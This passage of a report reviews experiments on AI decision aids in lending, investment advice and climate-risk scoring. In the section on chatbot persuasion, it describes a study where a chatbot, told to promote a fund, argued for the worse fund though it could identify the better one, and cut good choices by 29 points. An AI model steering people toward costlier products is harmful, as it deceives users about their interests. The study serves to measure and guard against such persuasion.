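Instead of adding explanations, a lender can give officers less information by coarsening the score, which means replacing it with a few broad categories. American mortgage lenders already see such categories. The automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large buyers of home loans, sort applications into groups such as "approve" or "refer". *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) studies where to draw the line between categories and tries this approach with officers.

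The participants were 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. Each made ten practice decisions and then 50 more on real past applications from Home Credit, an international lender. They saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three outside credit scores. They earned 10 cents each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or refused one who had not.

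The AI had learned from about 300,000 Home Credit applicants and estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Every specialist worked under all five conditions, in random order, with ten applications in each:

| Shown besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 68% |
| AI's estimate, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the estimate is above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the estimate is above 50 | 74% |
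| Whether the estimate is above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66 percent of the time, so the specialists added little on their own. Seeing the full estimate raised their accuracy by about 2 points, which could be chance. The message about the 50 percent line raised accuracy by 4 points over the full estimate and by 6 over no AI. The 4-point gain has a 95 percent interval from just under 1 point to about 7, and it falls to 3 points when the researchers account for differences in difficulty between applications. With the message, specialists took 43 seconds per application, about 3 seconds less than with the full estimate.

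### Why less detail can improve a decision

Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55 percent chance of repaying, while the specialist, after reading the application, would have said 35 percent. The specialist should approve, because the AI's estimate already takes into account everything in the application, and a correct approval is worth as much as a correct refusal. But a specialist who weights the two estimates equally arrives at 45 percent and refuses.

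Now suppose the screen shows only that the AI's estimate is above 50, and that estimates above 50 average 75. The specialist averages 75 with their own estimate of 35, gets 55 percent and approves the loan. The specialist makes the right decision because the screen doesn't show how narrowly this applicant passed.

The same calculation for a few other applicants, with an average of 30 below the line, shows what a lender gains and loses by hiding the score:

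| AI's estimate | Specialist's own estimate | Right decision | With the full estimate | With the yes/no message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 35 | Approve | Refuse (45) | Approve (55) |
| 45 | 65 | Refuse | Approve (55) | Refuse (47.5) |
| 90 | 35 | Approve | Approve (62.5) | Approve (55) |
| 90 | 15 | Approve | Approve (52.5) | Refuse (45) |

The message corrects the two decisions near the line. It worsens the decision about the applicant whom the AI rates at 90 and the specialist at 15, because the specialist no longer sees how confident the AI is. Whether the lender gains overall depends on how many applicants of each kind it has. In the experiment, the gains were larger than the losses.

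The numbers here are invented, but the specialists behaved roughly this way. Dreyfuss and Hoong plotted decisions against both estimates and found that the specialists had given too much weight to their own reading of the application. They followed the 50 percent message fairly closely when their own estimate was between about 40 and 90, and often overruled it outside that range.

The position of the line determines what advice specialists get about borderline applicants. With the line at 70, the applicant with a 55 percent chance gets a "no", which pushes the specialist towards the wrong decision, while with the line at 30, an applicant with a 45 percent chance gets a "yes". Specialists partly allowed for this by approving more applicants after a "yes" at 70 than after a "yes" at 30, but the adjustment was too small to make up for the lost information.

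A cutoff of 50 percent was right only because both kinds of mistake cost the same in the experiment. The bank that could lose $9,000 or gain $1,000 on the bakery would need a cutoff of 90 percent. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists what cutoff they would prefer, many chose one above 50 percent. The researchers connect this with training that teaches lenders to pick out clearly good applicants. A higher cutoff would be sensible in a job where a default costs much more than a lost customer, though it was wrong for this task.

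### Better compliance, not better understanding

The AI in this experiment had every figure the specialists saw and others they did not, and its estimate alone would have given the right decision 82 percent of the time. Any departure from its recommendation therefore lowered the specialists' expected accuracy. The yes/no message helped because it made them follow the recommendation more often. It did not improve their understanding of the model, and it showed them less of what the model did.

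In such a case, the lender would do even better by letting the model decide. The message closed only about a third of the gap between the specialists' accuracy with the full estimate and the AI's accuracy alone. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that lenders often cannot remove the person, for instance because of legal liability, and propose coarsening for those cases.

Hiding the score can be harmful when the officer has soft information. Suppose the bank requires a 90 percent chance of repayment and the model gives the bakery 80, so the officer sees only "below 90". If the story about the landlord raises the chance by 12 points, the loan is worth making. But the officer would see the same message for a business with a score of 20, where 12 more points would not be nearly enough, and could not tell the two cases apart without the scores.

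In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) finds a similar limit in theory. Coarsening information can sometimes lead a biased person to the best possible decisions without losing any of the information's value. But redesigning information does least to correct bias in the decisions where information is most valuable.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that coarsening did not help in an online fact-checking experiment. Like the loan specialists, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Showing people its predictions in the other cases brought a negligible gain. The experiment's coarse signal gave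 the average score within each band rather than a yes or no, and the participants were not professionals. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

A single message does not suit every officer. Compared with no AI, the 50 percent message raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6, although both were about equally accurate without help. Less experienced specialists also gained more. Of the 149 specialists, 69 wanted the full estimate in future decisions, 45 wanted a yes/no message and 35 wanted no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cutoff for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but they had only ten decisions per person and condition to fit their model of how specialists decide. They planned to test the prediction in a second experiment with 200 to 300 lending staff, registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and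 Dreyfuss, 2025).

### A slider for the lender's own judgement

One design for people who have information the model lacks comes from trade credit. Suppliers often know things about a customer that a scoring company does not, such as a recent, unusually large order. In *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), the researchers worked with Credit2B, a platform that collects payment records from suppliers. Its neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100, and the platform uses that score to recommend a credit limit.

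On 30 November 2018, Credit2B added a slider to the screens of about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random. The slider started at the recommended limit, and suppliers could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". The instructions told them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers still saw only the recommended limit. Neither group knew about the experiment.

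Suppliers could already depart from the recommended limit before the slider launched, and the amount they lent differed from it by 62 percent on average. But many needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved in their own company, and the slider made discretion easier by letting them change the limit shown in that report. After the launch, the gap between actual and recommended lending grew 18 percent more for suppliers with the slider than for those without. Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

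Suppliers with the slider lent more to customers with low scores, yet over the next two months their late payments fell 13 percent more than those of suppliers without it. Debts owed to them were also less likely to go to a collection agency, and their customers' ratings from Experian, a separate credit bureau, improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. If the model's scores had been more reliable than the suppliers' judgment, lending more to low-scoring customers should have increased defaults.

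The improvement came from private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For publicly traded companies and private ones with such accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues think this is because human judgement helps where the model has little data. The result also suggests that human judgement will help less as models gain access to more sources.

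The suppliers also used the slider to compete. When a customer bought from many suppliers, those with the slider lent more freely and had worse payment records than those without, but their total sales orders grew 68 percent more. The model predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, so an increase in credit that looks like a mistake by that measure may be a good decision for a supplier that wants the customer's business. But the researchers could not trace the extra orders to particular customers, and the order figures include customers' own projections, so it is unclear whether the riskier lending led to the extra sales.

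In *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the study, Sutherland (2020) questions whether private information explains the results. If it did, suppliers should have changed limits most for long-standing customers, whom they know best, but they mostly changed them for newer ones. Costello and colleagues answer that suppliers investigate new customers carefully, while the model has few of their past transactions to learn from. Sutherland also considers the simpler explanation that the slider made the credit limit more noticeable. If so, a reminder to review the limit might have worked nearly as well.

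The data cannot settle this, partly because Credit2B did not save the slider's position, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts suppliers lent. They also did not register their comparisons between types of customer in advance, and Costello served on the platform's advisory board. The later journal version, *Machine plus man* (2020), again reports larger effects for customers without social media accounts, and also in competitive markets.

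A bank that copies the slider should at least store the model's limit, the officer's limit and the reason for the change. Otherwise, the changed limit in the loan file looks like the model's own recommendation, and nobody can later work out whether the officer's changes helped.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Another way to protect an officer's judgement is to ask for it before showing the score. An officer who has already written down "approve" has to notice the conflict when the model recommends refusal, rather than just accepting its answer. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI.

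The evidence for deciding before seeing the AI's output is weaker in lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong ran a small test of this. In nine out of ten cases, chosen at random, specialists estimated the chance of repayment both before and after they saw the second piece of information, which was usually the AI's output. In the remaining cases, they gave an estimate only at the end. Neither the early estimate nor showing the AI's output before the application had a systematic effect on their decisions.

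This was a weak test because only about 600 decisions with AI help were made without an early estimate, so a difference in accuracy of less than about 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Deciding first should also keep people from relying too much on the AI, but these specialists relied too much on themselves. Writing down an estimate first is unlikely to make people more willing to change it.

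Asking officers to decide before they see the score should therefore help most when they follow the model too readily and also have information it lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. If an officer has no such information, forming an opinion first takes time and adds nothing to the decision.

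A lender can also use officers' recorded first opinions to check whether they have information that the model lacks. Among applicants to whom the model gave an 80 percent chance of repaying, the lender can compare those whom officers rated as good with those they rated as poor. If 88 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second repaid, the officers had information that the model lacked. If 80 percent of both groups repaid, their ratings added nothing to the score. The lender needs repayment records for both groups, so it would have to lend to some applicants whom officers rated as poor. Officers also have to give their ratings before seeing the score, because a later rating may partly reflect it.

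### Choosing a design

How to present a score depends more on whether loan officers have information the model lacks than on any general preference for simple or detailed screens. If they have none and the model is more accurate than they are, the evidence favours a yes/no message or full automation. If they do have extra information, they need to see the score itself to judge whether that information is enough to change the decision. They also need a full file, the model's reasons and an easy way to record an override.

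One bank may need both designs. It could show officers a yes/no message when the model has plenty of data about an applicant, and the full score with reasons when it does not. An officer can add little to the model's assessment of a salaried applicant with ten years of credit records. A new family business with few accounts is more like the private companies for which the slider helped. None of the four experiments tested this mixture, though, and the car lender found that people do not do better on every difficult file.

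The cost of each error determines the cutoff for a yes/no message, and it should also affect how easy it is to override the model. A lender that recovers most of its money after a default, like the one in Zhejiang, loses relatively little from a bad approval. It can make overrides easy and concentrate on finding good applicants whom the model refused, which is where explanations helped in Wang's experiment. A bank that loses nine times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan should make it easy to refuse applicants the model would approve. Approving those the model would refuse should be harder, perhaps requiring a second signature, so a slider that moves equally easily in both directions is a poor fit.

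None of the experiments measured whether officers understood the model better after months or years of using it. The loan specialists took part in one online session of about an hour, and the slider study followed payments for two months. Wang's and Lu's evaluators made better decisions when they saw the reasons for the model's output, but an evaluator can catch a contradiction in one file without learning where the model tends to fail. Officers may also stop reading the reasons once they have seen several hundred sensible ones.

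A yes/no message could make it especially hard for officers to learn how the model scores files and where it goes wrong. Suppose the model's scores for restaurants slip from 98 to 91 percent over a year because of an error in the data. An officer who sees the scores may wonder why they fell, while one who sees only "above 90" would see no change. A lender could test how much this matters by randomly assigning officers to see either the score or the yes/no message. After a year, it could give them old files without the model's output and ask them to guess each score and say where they expect the model to be wrong.

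## Investment advice from bankers who use AI

A loan officer decides for the bank, but customers who get investment advice decide for themselves whether to follow it. A banker who works with an AI can therefore affect both the advice and how many customers follow it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested both effects with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans.

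### How the bank produced the advice

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. It predicted default from the loan's amount, term, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and job. It was right 73 percent of the time on loans left out of the training data. It put each loan into one of seven risk classes and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

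For the joint advice, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, chose a risk class and made a recommendation. Then they saw the AI's risk class and gave their final answer. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers could not copy it. Bankers earned €10 if a randomly chosen recommendation from each round was right, and took about ten minutes overall.

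The bankers used the AI but often disagreed with it. Their recommendations matched the AI's in about 58 percent of cases before they saw its risk class, and in 70 percent of the 270 final recommendations they made afterwards. On average, their final risk class was almost one class away from the AI's.

A recommendation was right if it favoured a loan that the borrower repaid or rejected one that defaulted. The joint advice was right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but the test was too small to establish that. Judging from the p-value, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The 3-point difference implies that the bankers were right in about 45 percent of the cases where they overrode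 the AI, slightly less than the half needed to match its accuracy.

The bankers had little chance to do better, because they had never met the borrowers and had no soft information about them.

### How closely customers followed it

The researchers picked ten of the 24 loans to show to customers. For each loan, the joint advice was the bankers' most common answer, although customers were told it came from one banker. Using the most common answer probably made the joint advice steadier than a single banker's would have been. The AI's advice and the joint advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. They differed on two, both of which were repaid. The AI recommended a €5,000 loan to a care worker earning €25,000, which the bankers rejected. The bankers recommended a €30,000 loan to an engineer earning €97,200, which the AI had rejected.

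In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, customers could invest €100 or keep it. They made all ten decisions on their own, then saw the advice and decided again. At least one in ten participants would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first received the AI's advice. The second received the joint advice and was told that a banker had worked with an AI. The third received the same joint advice but was told only about the banker. After the researchers dropped seven customers who gave the same answer throughout, the groups had 45, 42 and 43 people.

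Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone, after adjustment for their first decisions, age and attitude to risk. Customers who were told only about the banker followed the joint advice at least as closely as those who were also told about the AI.

The 15.5-point difference comes essentially from four loans. The regression gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so only loans with identical advice in both groups can show the effect of naming a banker. On those four, customers followed the advice in 79 percent of cases when it came from a banker with an AI and in 68 percent when it came from the AI alone. The advice on all four was right, so the field experiment shows that a banker's involvement made customers follow good advice more often, but not how it affects their response to bad advice.

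The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point effect could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues think customers rely more on a banker when they feel uncertain. But of the four loans with identical advice, the two riskier ones came with a warning not to invest and the two safer ones with a recommendation to invest. Customers may just take a warning more seriously from a banker than from a machine.

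### Whether customers gained

According to the paper, payoffs were 45 percent higher with the joint advice. This figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives very heavy weight to losing a whole stake. In money, the gain is roughly €8 per €100 decision.

Even that gain applies only to the four loans on which the advice was right. The published loan details allow a calculation of what a customer would have earned on all ten by following a simple rule:

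| Rule | Average payoff per €100 |
|---|---|
| Never invest | €100 |
| Always follow the AI | €107 |
| Always follow the joint advice | €111 |
| Invest in every loan | €112 |

Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it, though payoffs also varied less. Both kinds of advice were against a business loan that would have turned €100 into €231. The claim that customers did better because they trusted the banker rests on only ten loans, which are too few to judge an adviser, and another ten might have reversed the ranking.

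### Where the extra trust came from

The descriptions customers read in the branches differed in more than the banker's involvement. Customers who read about a banker were also told that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them, while the AI group got no such assurance.

The researchers removed this difference in an online experiment in 2024. All participants saw the same ten loans and the same advice, and were told that the advice was right about 70 percent of the time. Some were told that it came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker with access to one. Among the 87 people in the analysis, the banker's involvement raised uptake by 7.1 points. The two estimates are not significantly different, but the lower one comes from the better-controlled comparison.

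Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning how secure and comfortable people feel about relying on an adviser. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and people with more of it followed the advice more often. Beliefs about accuracy did not seem to explain the effect. Before hearing who their adviser was, participants expected an AI to be right 69 percent of the time, a banker 65 percent and a banker with an AI 76 percent, but allowing for these expectations barely changed the result.

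This explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers tested five possible reasons on 87 people, and only emotional trust gave a significant result. They also had trouble measuring the main alternative, trust in the adviser's competence, because answers to the three questions about it were inconsistent.

A banker's involvement does not always make people more likely to follow advice either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (OSC, 2024), the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, gave people a suggestion for investing a hypothetical $20,000 and told them it came from a human, an AI tool or a human using one. How closely people followed the suggestion differed only slightly between the three sources, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the suggestions blindly, since they followed sound ones more than unsound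 ones.

### Is higher uptake a reason to involve a banker?

HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), a press release about the savings-bank study, calls the human in the loop a potential "strategic advantage". A banker's involvement can help customers who would otherwise ignore good advice because it comes from an AI.

But the same trust can lead customers to follow bad advice. Suppose a banker's name makes customers follow the advice in 15 more decisions out of every 100. As with overrides, the result depends on how often the advice is right. If it is right in 70 percent of those 15 cases, customers make 6 more correct decisions overall, and if it is right in 40 percent, they make 3 fewer.

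Yang and colleagues warn about this, but they do not report separately how often customers followed wrong advice. If the trust is emotional, customers would trust a banker who approved every AI recommendation unread as much as one who studied each loan.

Customers also seem to hold the human responsible. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI helped catch a human adviser's errors. Participants lost trust mainly in the adviser and gave the AI little credit for the correction. This gives a bank a reason to keep its bankers competent, since customers will blame them for mistakes. It also suggests that customers take a banker's name to mean that somebody has checked the advice, so a bank that puts a banker's name on unchecked advice misleads them.

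### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Many investors now consult an AI without an adviser. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54 percent had used AI for investment information. They also ran an online experiment to test what happens when a chatbot has instructions to promote a particular product.

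Participants first chose how much of an income of 100 units to pay into an index fund in each of six periods. Then they chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3 percent. For a payment of x, the final value is proportional to

A: (x − 2) × 0.91  B: (x − 6) × 0.97.

Before growth, someone who pays in 50 units gets 43.7 from fund A and 42.7 from fund B. Someone who pays in 100 gets 89.2 from A and 91.2 from B. The break-even point is about 67 units. Because both funds track the same index, the better fund for a given amount stays better whatever the market does, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing the other.

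The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it the fees and the participant's payment and randomly assigned it a fund to promote, but gave it no arguments to use. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99 percent of the time.

The table shows how many participants chose the better fund. Without advice, 64 percent did.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
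|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

The neutral chatbot raised good choices by almost 24 points or cut them by 29, depending on its instructions. Each chatbot version had 600 participants, so these effects are well established. Only 200 investors dealt with professionals, and when professionals and chatbots both promoted the worse fund, the difference between them could be due to chance.

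Telling participants about the conflict of interest did not protect them. Those with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might earn a bonus from their choice, though not which fund would trigger it, and they followed the advice as closely as those with the neutral chatbot. Participants also had trouble telling good advice from bad afterwards. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.1 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.8 when it had promoted the worse one.

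Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect investors. Participants who paid in at least 67 units scored higher on financial literacy than those who paid in less, and 88 percent of them chose the better fund without advice. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 48 percent chose the better one. But this group may not have understood the fees as well as the 88 percent suggests, because the better fund for them, B, also had the lower percentage fee. Among people who paid in less, for whom A was better, only 28 percent chose it without advice. Many in both groups probably just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee.

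Financial knowledge may make people more willing to act on their trust in AI advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found a slightly stronger link between trust in the advice and the intention to rely on it among people with higher financial literacy.

The experiment applies most directly to chatbots from companies with something to sell. It doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot without such instructions steers people to worse funds. The stakes were also small, since the two funds differed by only about 2 percent for typical payments, and participants might have checked more carefully if their own savings had been involved.

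Replacing the chatbot with a human would not have solved the problem, because professionals on commission also steered most investors to the worse fund. A banker protects customers from a biased model only if the bank does not pay the banker to recommend the same products.

### Investors who credit themselves with the tool's ability

Investors who use a chatbot may also come to overestimate what they can do without it. *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2025) reports three experiments on this with a fictional tool called FinGPT.

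In the first, 264 accounting students answered questions about two companies' earnings releases. One group typed questions to FinGPT and watched its answers appear word by word. A second group saw essentially the same answers as a fixed text, and a third had no AI. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 11, how well they could answer such questions about another company without help, and took a ten-question quiz on what they had read.

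| Group | Rating of own unaided ability | Quiz score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive FinGPT | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Fixed FinGPT text | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| No AI | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The interactive group rated itself highest but learned less than the group with the fixed text. Croom thinks interacting with the tool gives people a sense of control over it, which makes it harder to judge the limits of their own ability. Both AI groups still learned more than the group without AI.

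The evidence is stronger for the quiz than for the self-ratings. The half-point gap between the AI groups' ratings has a one-sided p-value of 0.036, or about 0.07 two-sided. In a second experiment, all 120 students typed their own questions, but some used a slower, less conversational version of FinGPT. The ratings gap was again about half a point (one-sided p = 0.052).

The third experiment used 389 people with stock market experience. Those with the interactive tool felt better able to evaluate the company as an investment when the questions required interpretation (8.5 compared with 7.9), but not when the questions were simple look-ups. Croom expected the same pattern in willingness to invest but did not find it. An indirect analysis linked the interactive tool to greater confidence, and greater confidence to more willingness to invest, though it cannot prove causation.

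In *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, participants who had a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. That can help someone who keeps all their savings in cash, but it can hurt someone who buys a single company's stock because a chatbot made the company's accounts seem easy to understand.

Croom suggests that tools should cite their sources to remind investors that they had help, but did not test this. None of the experiments included bankers. If bankers react as the participants did, a banker who has spent a year discussing funds with a chatbot may feel well qualified to check its answers when they are not.

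### What the banker has to know

Bankers with the final say can protect customers only if they know what the model is set up to achieve. The chatbot in the fund experiment could identify the better fund and still argued for the other. It could do this without false arguments because each fund had one fee that was lower than the other's. A banker who checked only whether the reasons were true could have approved the advice. The banker needs to see the model's instructions or compare the costs independently. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms screen for such cases. Firms would not recommend a product if an equivalent one always left the customer with at least as much money, unless they documented a reason specific to that customer. Software could do most of this screening.

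The banker also has to know which facts about the client affect the advice. For *One Size Fits None* (2026), Ross and Lo gave leading language models 1,000 invented client profiles and analysed what drove the models' recommendations. They describe a failure they call heuristic collapse, in which a model mentions the client's whole situation but bases its advice on only one or two features. According to Greubel and colleagues, the models relied heavily on risk tolerance and responded little to other characteristics. Web search reduced the problem unevenly.

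A banker can check whether a model is ignoring part of a customer's situation by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a customer is comfortable with risk but needs the money for a house deposit next year. If the model recommends the same share fund after the banker changes "next year" to "in 20 years", it is ignoring when the customer needs the money. Bankers are well placed to catch such mistakes because they can talk to the customer. The savings-bank experiment left out this advantage, since all customers in a group got the same advice.

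The banker also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the model makes. The savings bank's customers read that the AI had identified 70 percent of the borrowers who defaulted in a test, but this figure doesn't measure how many good borrowers it rejected. On the ten loans, two of the AI's three mistakes were rejections of borrowers who repaid. A banker who knew only the 70 percent figure would look for missed defaults and overlook the more common mistake.

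Finally, bankers need to know how good their corrections are. The savings bank's two-round procedure produced the records needed to measure this, but ten loans per banker are too few to learn much about any individual. With a few hundred loans per banker, a bank could see whose changes help and on which kinds of loans.

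## Physical climate-risk scores used by investors and banks

The researchers at the savings bank knew which recommendations were right, because every borrower had already repaid or defaulted. Scores for physical climate risk, the possible loss to an asset from floods, heat, fire, storms and similar hazards, are much harder to check. A bank that lends against a warehouse today may wait decades to learn whether the warehouse's flood score was right. Many banks and investors buy these scores from specialist vendors, so their staff have to judge a number they did not produce and cannot yet compare with events.

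### How a vendor scores one building

To score the physical climate risk to a riverside warehouse worth $5 million, a vendor starts with climate models, which simulate the atmosphere and oceans in grid cells typically 100 to 250 kilometres wide. One cell can cover a whole city and its surroundings, so the vendor uses regional models or statistics to estimate the local weather.

Buyers rarely see which climate models a score uses. *Why Vendors Disagree* (Steinberg, 2026), a study for the Investor Leadership Network, a group of large investors, found that some vendors use four or five models for certain hazards and others use more than 30. One vendor uses only the model that projects the largest increase in each hazard, such as the wettest model for floods, so its score is close to a worst case, while another vendor's score is an average.

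The second step is to determine the local hazard, for example how deep the water gets at the warehouse. The vendor has to estimate how much rain the soil absorbs, how fast the river carries the rest away and where it overflows. Engineers use a roughness value to describe how much a river bed slows the water. *The Complexity Cascade* (Kelly, 2026) reports that equally defensible values for the same clean, straight channel can differ by 50 percent or more. Steinberg adds that even some leading elevation maps can be wrong by up to a metre.

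The third step is exposure, or what is in the way of the hazard, and it depends on finding the building. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) gave vendors incomplete details of 20 properties, and one vendor placed a well-known Boston store on a similarly named road in Atlanta, about 1,500 kilometres away (*A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments*, 2025). To score a company's shares, a vendor must first find the company's sites. Steinberg's vendors found between 189 and 949 sites for the manufacturer 3M.

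Vulnerability, the fourth step, is how badly the hazard would damage the building. Vendors usually estimate this from a damage curve, which gives the share of a building's value lost at each depth of water. Most of the vendors in Steinberg's study use curves for a few broad types of building. Several take their curves from HAZUS, a tool from the US disaster agency FEMA. FEMA does not advise applying HAZUS loss estimates to individual buildings.

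Finally, the vendor converts the damage into a financial loss. Suppose a 1-in-100-year flood would leave 60 centimetres of water around the warehouse. The floor is 20 centimetres above the ground, so the water inside would be 40 centimetres deep. If the curve gives 25 percent damage at that depth, the flood would cost $1.25 million. It has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $12,500 a year. The vendor repeats this for floods of other sizes and adds up the results to get the average annual loss.

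In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. The figures are invented, but the changes are within or close to the range of error or disagreement that Steinberg and Kelly describe.

| Assumption | Water inside | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 cm | 25% | $12,500 |
| Ground is 40 cm higher than on the map | 0 cm | 0% | $0 |
| Ground is 40 cm lower than on the map | 80 cm | 40% | $20,000 |
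| Another damage curve | 40 cm | 15% | $7,500 |
| The same flood comes once in 50 years | 40 cm | 25% | $25,000 |

The first estimate equals 0.25 percent of the warehouse's value per year, and the others range from 0 to 0.5 percent. A vendor that reports 0.2500 percent gives false precision, meaning more digits than the method can support. Steinberg found vendors reporting losses to the fourth decimal place. A very detailed map can mislead in the same way, because a flood depth for every 3-metre square looks like a measurement even when the ground height is uncertain by a metre.

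Buyers of physical climate-risk scores may not know which losses the vendor left out. None of the seven vendors in Steinberg's study counted losses from broken supply chains, power cuts or blocked roads. A warehouse could therefore get an excellent score and still lose a month's business because lorries cannot reach it.

### Seven vendors and a Paris motorway

Steinberg sent the vendors an invented portfolio and a list of 24 questions, and worked with them from June 2025 to April 2026. For three properties, he compared the hazards each vendor ranked as most and second most damaging. No two vendors agreed on the top two. Most agreed only on a warehouse in Singapore, where six of the seven ranked extreme heat first.

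One vendor also warned of wildfire at that warehouse, which stands in an industrial district with almost nothing to burn. Steinberg infers that the vendor's model accounts for whether the weather is hot and dry enough for fire but not for vegetation. A person who knows the district could reject the warning at once, but someone who sees only the score might pay for fire protection.

Three properties are a small sample, and ranking hazards means comparing risks as different as heat and flood damage. The flood test was more direct. Six vendors assessed eleven points on the A4 motorway near Paris, and Steinberg counted any projected water depth above zero millimetres in a 1-in-100-year flood by mid-century as flooding. All six vendors projected flooding at one point, 28 metres from the Seine, but they disagreed widely about the other ten.

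To measure this, he used Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the average share of vendor pairs that agree at a point. If four vendors say yes and two say no, for example, 7 of the 15 possible pairs agree. Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If a share q of all verdicts is "yes", then

Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)².

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The vendors scored 0.008. If half of their verdicts were "yes", they would agree in 50.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Without the one unanimous point, they would agree in only about 45 percent of pairs.

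The verdicts varied enough that kappa is not misleadingly low, as it can be when nearly all verdicts are the same. Steinberg also reports an average entropy of 0.78, where 0 is full agreement and 1 is an even split. A five-to-one split has an entropy of 0.65 and a four-to-two split 0.92, so the vendors were often divided.

Kappa measures how much the vendors agree beyond chance, not how accurate they are. It would be about zero even if one vendor were right everywhere and the other five guessed at random, and it could be high if all six used the same faulty elevation map and made the same mistakes. The zero-millimetre cut-off probably exaggerated the disagreement, since a vendor that predicted very shallow flooding counted as contradicting one that predicted none.

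### GARP's 100 properties

In a larger comparison, GARP asked 13 vendors to assess 100 properties in Britain, mainland Europe, Asia and the United States, though not every vendor could supply every figure. For some properties, one vendor found high exposure to a hazard and another found none.

GARP compared eight vendors' estimates of the share of each building's value that a 1-in-200-year flood would destroy in 2030, known as the damage ratio. The correlations between pairs of vendors ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. One vendor's figures account for 4 percent of the variation in the other's at a correlation of 0.2, compared with 81 percent at 0.9. A bank that switched between the two vendors with the lowest correlation would therefore get an almost unrelated list of risky buildings.

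Some of the disagreement came from labels rather than from forecasts. For a property in Hong Kong, the vendors' estimates of days above 35°C ranged from 0 to 192 a year, but the zero came from a vendor that had classed the property as not exposed to heat. GARP also had to mix brief gusts with sustained winds when it compared cyclones. It calls its results indicative because a real client would discuss such points with the vendor, although a client who receives only a data file would not know to ask about them.

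GARP told all the vendors to use the same high-emissions scenario, but they still assumed between 3.2 and 5.7°C of warming by 2100, partly because they measured warming from different starting points. Vendors that assumed more warming did not consistently predict deeper floods, so much of the disagreement must come from other choices, such as how they model the flow of water and where it collects.

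### Similar totals, different streets

A comparison of two models of flooding in Los Angeles in today's climate provides stronger evidence for this. Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024), in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, tested data from First Street, an American climate-risk firm, against a model built at the University of California, Irvine. Both models used the same federal rainfall statistics, but the Irvine model had more detail on local channels, levees and underground drains.

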